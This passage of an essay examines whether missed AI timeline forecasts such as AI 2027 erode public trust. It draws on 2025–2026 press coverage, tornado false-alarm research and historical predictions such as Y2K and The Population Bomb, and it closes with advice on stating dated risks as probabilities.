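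The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complaining of "substantial errors" in the coverage. Reporters' main error was to compare 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast, with a median from the new one. If a forecaster's most likely year is 2027 and her median is 2030, a reporter who makes this comparison will announce a three-year delay even though her forecast has not changed.

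Several papers had also attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo, because the project's website displayed Lifland's settings by default. The project accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and it changed the website.

The delay that reporters described was real, however. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had. Kokotajlo wrote on X that his own timelines were only a bit longer than before. His judgement had shifted less than the model's forecast, but a reader could understandably think that he was playing the change down.

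### What the White House concluded from GPT-5

In Washington, trust fell before any predicted date had passed, not afterwards as in the crying-wolf argument. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate in every subject. The journalist Garrison Lovely describes the reaction in an article for MIT Technology Review that December, which also appeared in Slovenian as *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*. Many people had expected a large step towards AGI, according to Lovely. Instead they got technical faults, and OpenAI suddenly withdrew older models, though it soon restored them. GPT-5 had record benchmark scores, but many users thought, perhaps unfairly, that it was worse in daily use.

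David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the predictions of doom had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and had now effectively been proved wrong.

One disappointing product could not prove that. *AI 2027* was four months old, and even its fast scenario extended more than a year ahead. Suppose an adviser had given AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and thought a disappointing GPT-5 was half as likely if AGI was that close as if it was not. His estimate should have fallen to about 11%. That is a large drop, but a government would normally prepare for an 11% risk.

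The forecasts probably also did little to reduce support for the worried side in this White House. According to Lovely, people who feared that AI was developing too slowly and that strict rules would hold it back saw the disappointment as an opportunity. Sacks and Krishnan had come to government from technology investing. A missed date gives an official who already opposes regulation an argument against it, but he might have opposed it anyway.

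Lovely asked leading researchers and policy experts, listed in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, about the apparent setback. Stuart Russell replied that his concern had never depended on AGI being imminent. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2067, he said, nobody would suggest waiting until 2066 to think about it. He added that we don't know how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI. This is a good argument against relaxing now, but planners also need to know how likely a catastrophe is.

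Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more worried about credibility. She expected that if AGI did not arrive in 2027, critics would tell everyone never to listen to the forecasters again. She thought this would be unfair to anyone who had put the chance at 20% and thought that worth attention. She also feared the backlash would hurt people concerned about AI safety who had never predicted an early date.

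The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has lost some trust for a more careful reason. He says in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* that he has studied the subject since 2017, and people around him have always said AGI is two years away. He treats this as some evidence for his view that countries gain more by spreading AI through the economy than by racing to AGI, and adds that forecasting technology is very difficult.

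Ding is right to discount people who have repeatedly made that forecast, but they were not typical of the field. In a large 2016 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within about 45 years. Anyone who remembers only the boldest forecasts will think experts have been wrong more often than they have been.

### Did alarm help the companies?

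Marcus blames the same forecasts for having too much influence. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who warned that AGI was close wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. By insisting that language models would soon change the world, they gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the models were vital to the nation. He thinks this may be partly why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human involved. OpenAI then signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes.

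Marcus also fears a crying-wolf problem when real AGI arrives. The complaint that people ignored the warnings is compatible with the complaint that they believed them, because a warning about AI contains two claims, that the technology will be very powerful and that it will be dangerous. An investor or a general can believe the first and ignore the second.

Marcus's account of the cause is harder to accept. Companies also attracted money because hundreds of millions of people used their products, and governments would have noticed a technology that writes software and finds security flaws even if no one had predicted the end of the world. He offers no way to tell how much of the investment came from the warnings. His charge is more plausible for particular decisions, such as the founding of OpenAI, where the people involved said safety was one of their reasons.

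His own forecasting record is also open to question. In the summer of 2025, he wrote that timelines of two or three years did not pass "the sniff test", and that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists at anything except menial work such as autocompleting code. By November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described frontier models as superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. His doubts about early AGI may still prove right. He also wants much more work on safety, and says that even ten or twenty years would not be a lot of time.

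### How these judgements stand after November 2026

Krishnan's claim that events had disproved imminent AGI is less convincing now. METR's report led the AI Futures Project to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That forecast may be wrong, but whether AGI is imminent is still an open question.

There is also new evidence against early dates. In the same month, OpenAI published richer data than METR had been able to release about Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI's models were improving only slightly faster than before. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implied. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released comparable detail. The contrast may therefore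 reflect a real difference between the companies or a difference between the measures.

It is too early for either side to claim vindication. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts will provide a fairer test. According to Patel's summary, Kokotajlo thinks there is more than a 50% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is 60% and an onlooker starts by trusting the two equally. If no such AI exists by then, she should put about 67% of her trust in Erdil. If it does exist, she should put 75% in Kokotajlo. Neither result would justify ignoring the forecaster who did worse.

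People who doubt AI progress have made mistakes too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander accuses Pinker, a psychologist, of having doubted with each new generation of GPT models since 2019 that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is hardly neutral, but if missed forecasts reduce trust in people who expected too much, they should also reduce trust in people who expected too little. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi thinks past errors of prediction are unimportant compared with what happens next. That goes too far, because someone who can't assess the arguments has little to judge by except forecasters' records.

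The final step of the crying-wolf argument, in which people ignore the next warning, does not fit what happened in 2026. On 30 September, nine months after newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of catastrophe, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had caused an international argument earlier that month, although he was repeating an old warning. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* pointed out that Bostrom had published similar fears in 2014 and asked why Coxon's posts made such an impact. It suggested that they may have been the last straw after growing unease about AI, and complained that journalists had been too credulous.

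Attention has led to little binding policy, though. Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax in September. Mother Jones reports that outside auditing is slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress, but that access still depends on what companies allow.

The newest warnings could create another credibility problem. Lifland wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones notes that this is an outlier even among people who fear extinction, most of whom expect such risks to be a few years away. It also describes those people as a small, closely connected group; Christiano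 and Cotra, for example, are married. If nothing like this has happened by May 2027, critics will probably hold that against the whole group, as Toner feared.

### Research on false alarms

Weather warnings provide the best evidence about the later steps of the argument. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so researchers can compare places that have had more false alarms with places that have had fewer.

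*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates. After allowing for other influences, such as the strength of the tornado, it found that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a common measure of how much places differ). False alarms may have caused the difference, but the study did not observe whether people had ignored warnings.

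Surveys of how people respond to tornado warnings have given mixed results on the effect of false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. People's impressions of the false-alarm rate did not match the real rate and did not predict what they did. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no link between a county's real false-alarm rate and protective action among 4,162 people surveyed in the southeastern states. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

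Failing to warn also damages trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger et al., 2015) found that people trusted the National Weather Service less if they thought it raised many false alarms or missed many tornadoes. A forecaster who stays quiet to protect her reputation may therefore still damage it if a disaster follows.

Even if false alarms make people less responsive, issuing fewer warnings may not protect more people. In a hypothetical town with ten tornadoes over several decades, a cautious forecaster issues 40 warnings and warns of all ten, while a stricter one issues 12 and warns of six. If 60% of residents shelter when the cautious forecaster warns them and 80% when the stricter one does, the average resident shelters from six tornadoes with the cautious forecaster and 4.8 with the stricter one. The stricter forecaster protects more people only if the extra false alarms reduce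 the response to the cautious forecaster's warnings to below 48%.

Two laboratory findings are more directly useful to AI forecasters. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, and gave them advice on what to do. People followed the advice less when it had produced many false alarms, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no clear difference. Giving them the probability of freezing improved their trust in the advice and their decisions. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2019), Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that when something an expert had called unlikely happened, she lost less credibility if she had given a number than if she had only used a word.

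None of this applies directly to AI. People in tornado country hear from one official service, and they sometimes see the tornado. AI warnings come from many people who disagree with each other, and they concern an event that has never happened. Listeners may be unable to tell good forecasters from bad ones and stop trusting any of them. But the prospect of an unprecedented disaster might still frighten people, however many predicted dates have passed.

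There is less research on whether an early date wins support in the first place. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a survey experiment in 2024 in which Americans read that very capable AI might arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date had little effect on support for policies to help workers, such as retraining. The study was about jobs, so the result might differ for a catastrophe. But it gives campaigners no reason to assume an earlier date will bring more support.

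### Comparisons with past predictions

In September 2026, Marc Hyden's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, published by the R Street Institute, compared the fear of AI with two earlier predictions. Hyden recalled that the Mayan calendar supposedly set the end of time for 21 December 2012, and that the climate activist Greta Thunberg seemed to forecast an apocalypse by 2023. He then quoted Coxon, who said things "could be out of control" by the end of 2027.

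The Mayan apocalypse prediction has little in common with warnings about AI. Scholars of the Maya did not believe the calendar predicted an apocalypse, and nobody had a serious account of how one would happen. Some leading AI researchers do believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and they can describe how it might happen. They may still be wrong, but the failure of a prediction that had no evidence behind it doesn't make that more likely.

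Thunberg's case shows how people confuse a deadline for action with a predicted date of catastrophe. In 2018 she shared a claim that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. The claim was badly exaggerated, but the five years were a deadline for stopping fossil fuel use, so human survival past 2023 doesn't refute it. Readers could make the same mistake with Coxon's date, because people could lose control of AI in 2027 and still be alive in 2028.

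Hyden wants companies to regulate themselves, not ignore safety. He fears that a bill like Sanders's would destroy American AI development and let China take the lead. This argument about China does not depend on the comparison with failed prophecies, because someone could accept it even if the danger were real.

Sceptics have a stronger comparison in *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes governments began. Famines killed millions in that decade, far fewer than he predicted. Better crops helped, but Ehrlich can't claim that action prevented the disaster, because he had said that no programme begun by then could. His example shows that experts with data and a plausible mechanism can be badly wrong about size and timing, and that forecasters who rule out prevention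 can't later use it to explain a missed prediction.

People who worry about AI often prefer the example of the millennium bug, or Y2K. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so computers might have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years correcting the programs, and governments shared information through a centre backed by the United Nations. The United States and Russia also worked together to prevent an error in missile-warning systems. When little went wrong, many people decided there had never been a problem.

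The Y2K fault was real, and the repairs certainly prevented some failures, but it is less clear that they prevented a catastrophe. Some countries and many small businesses did much less work and also had few serious problems. They may have relied less on computers or benefited from corrected software that others had paid for, but their experience suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. AI also differs from Y2K in an important way, because programmers knew exactly how to fix two-digit dates, while there is no agreed method for controlling a superintelligence.

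A forecast can also change its own outcome. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. The whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. The agency had also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by the same date if 70% of patients were isolated well enough to stop them infecting others, so the higher estimate was not simply a failed prediction. The response grew rapidly, but some foreign-built treatment centres opened after cases had already fallen, so the forecast can't explain all of the decline.

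*AI 2027* could be credited with a similar success if governments or companies slowed down because of it, but its forecasters would have to show that the slowdown was large enough to explain the error. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks could explain an error of a couple of months, but not one of three years. If Marcus is right, the warnings could instead make AI arrive sooner, and a correct date would then be partly the forecasters' own doing.

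### How to state a dated risk

The evidence favours giving a probability for each of several dates and clearly stating the event and conditions. A forecaster might give a 25% chance that AI replaces a company's human researchers by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030, if nobody deliberately slows down. She might then give a 20% chance that people lose control within five years of that replacement. If the first date passes without this happening, she can revise her dates without withdrawing the 20%, and critics can see which part was wrong.

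"Loss of control" needs defining too. After Lifland's November warning, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people used such phrases to mean human extinction, while others meant a gradual loss of influence. "Reasonable chance" is also too vague for anyone to judge afterwards whether Christiano's forecast was good.

A forecast's headline should match its text. The November post forecast a superhuman AI researcher, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, but its title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, named a different event and left out the condition. If 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, few people will remember more than the title. To its credit, the team publishes its revisions in both directions and keeps the old forecasts online. It could make revisions harder to misreport by putting the old and new medians side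 by side whenever it announces a change.

Forecasters can also make predictions that are testable before the main date. Redwood Research's critique of Anthropic gave powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance and called for the company to add intermediate predictions. These let people correct a forecast while there is still time to act on it, and they give the forecaster a record that does not depend on one dramatic event.

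There is little evidence that predicting an early date wins campaigners enough extra support to justify the loss of trust if the date passes without a catastrophe. They may object that careful language doesn't move politicians, and a page of qualifications can hide a serious risk, but they can express their uncertainty with a single number instead. They can also be blunt about how bad the outcome would be and how little preparation exists without sounding certain about the year. When they propose a law, they can say it is meant to reduce a 10% risk, so that a year without a catastrophe need not be treated as proof that the law was a mistake.
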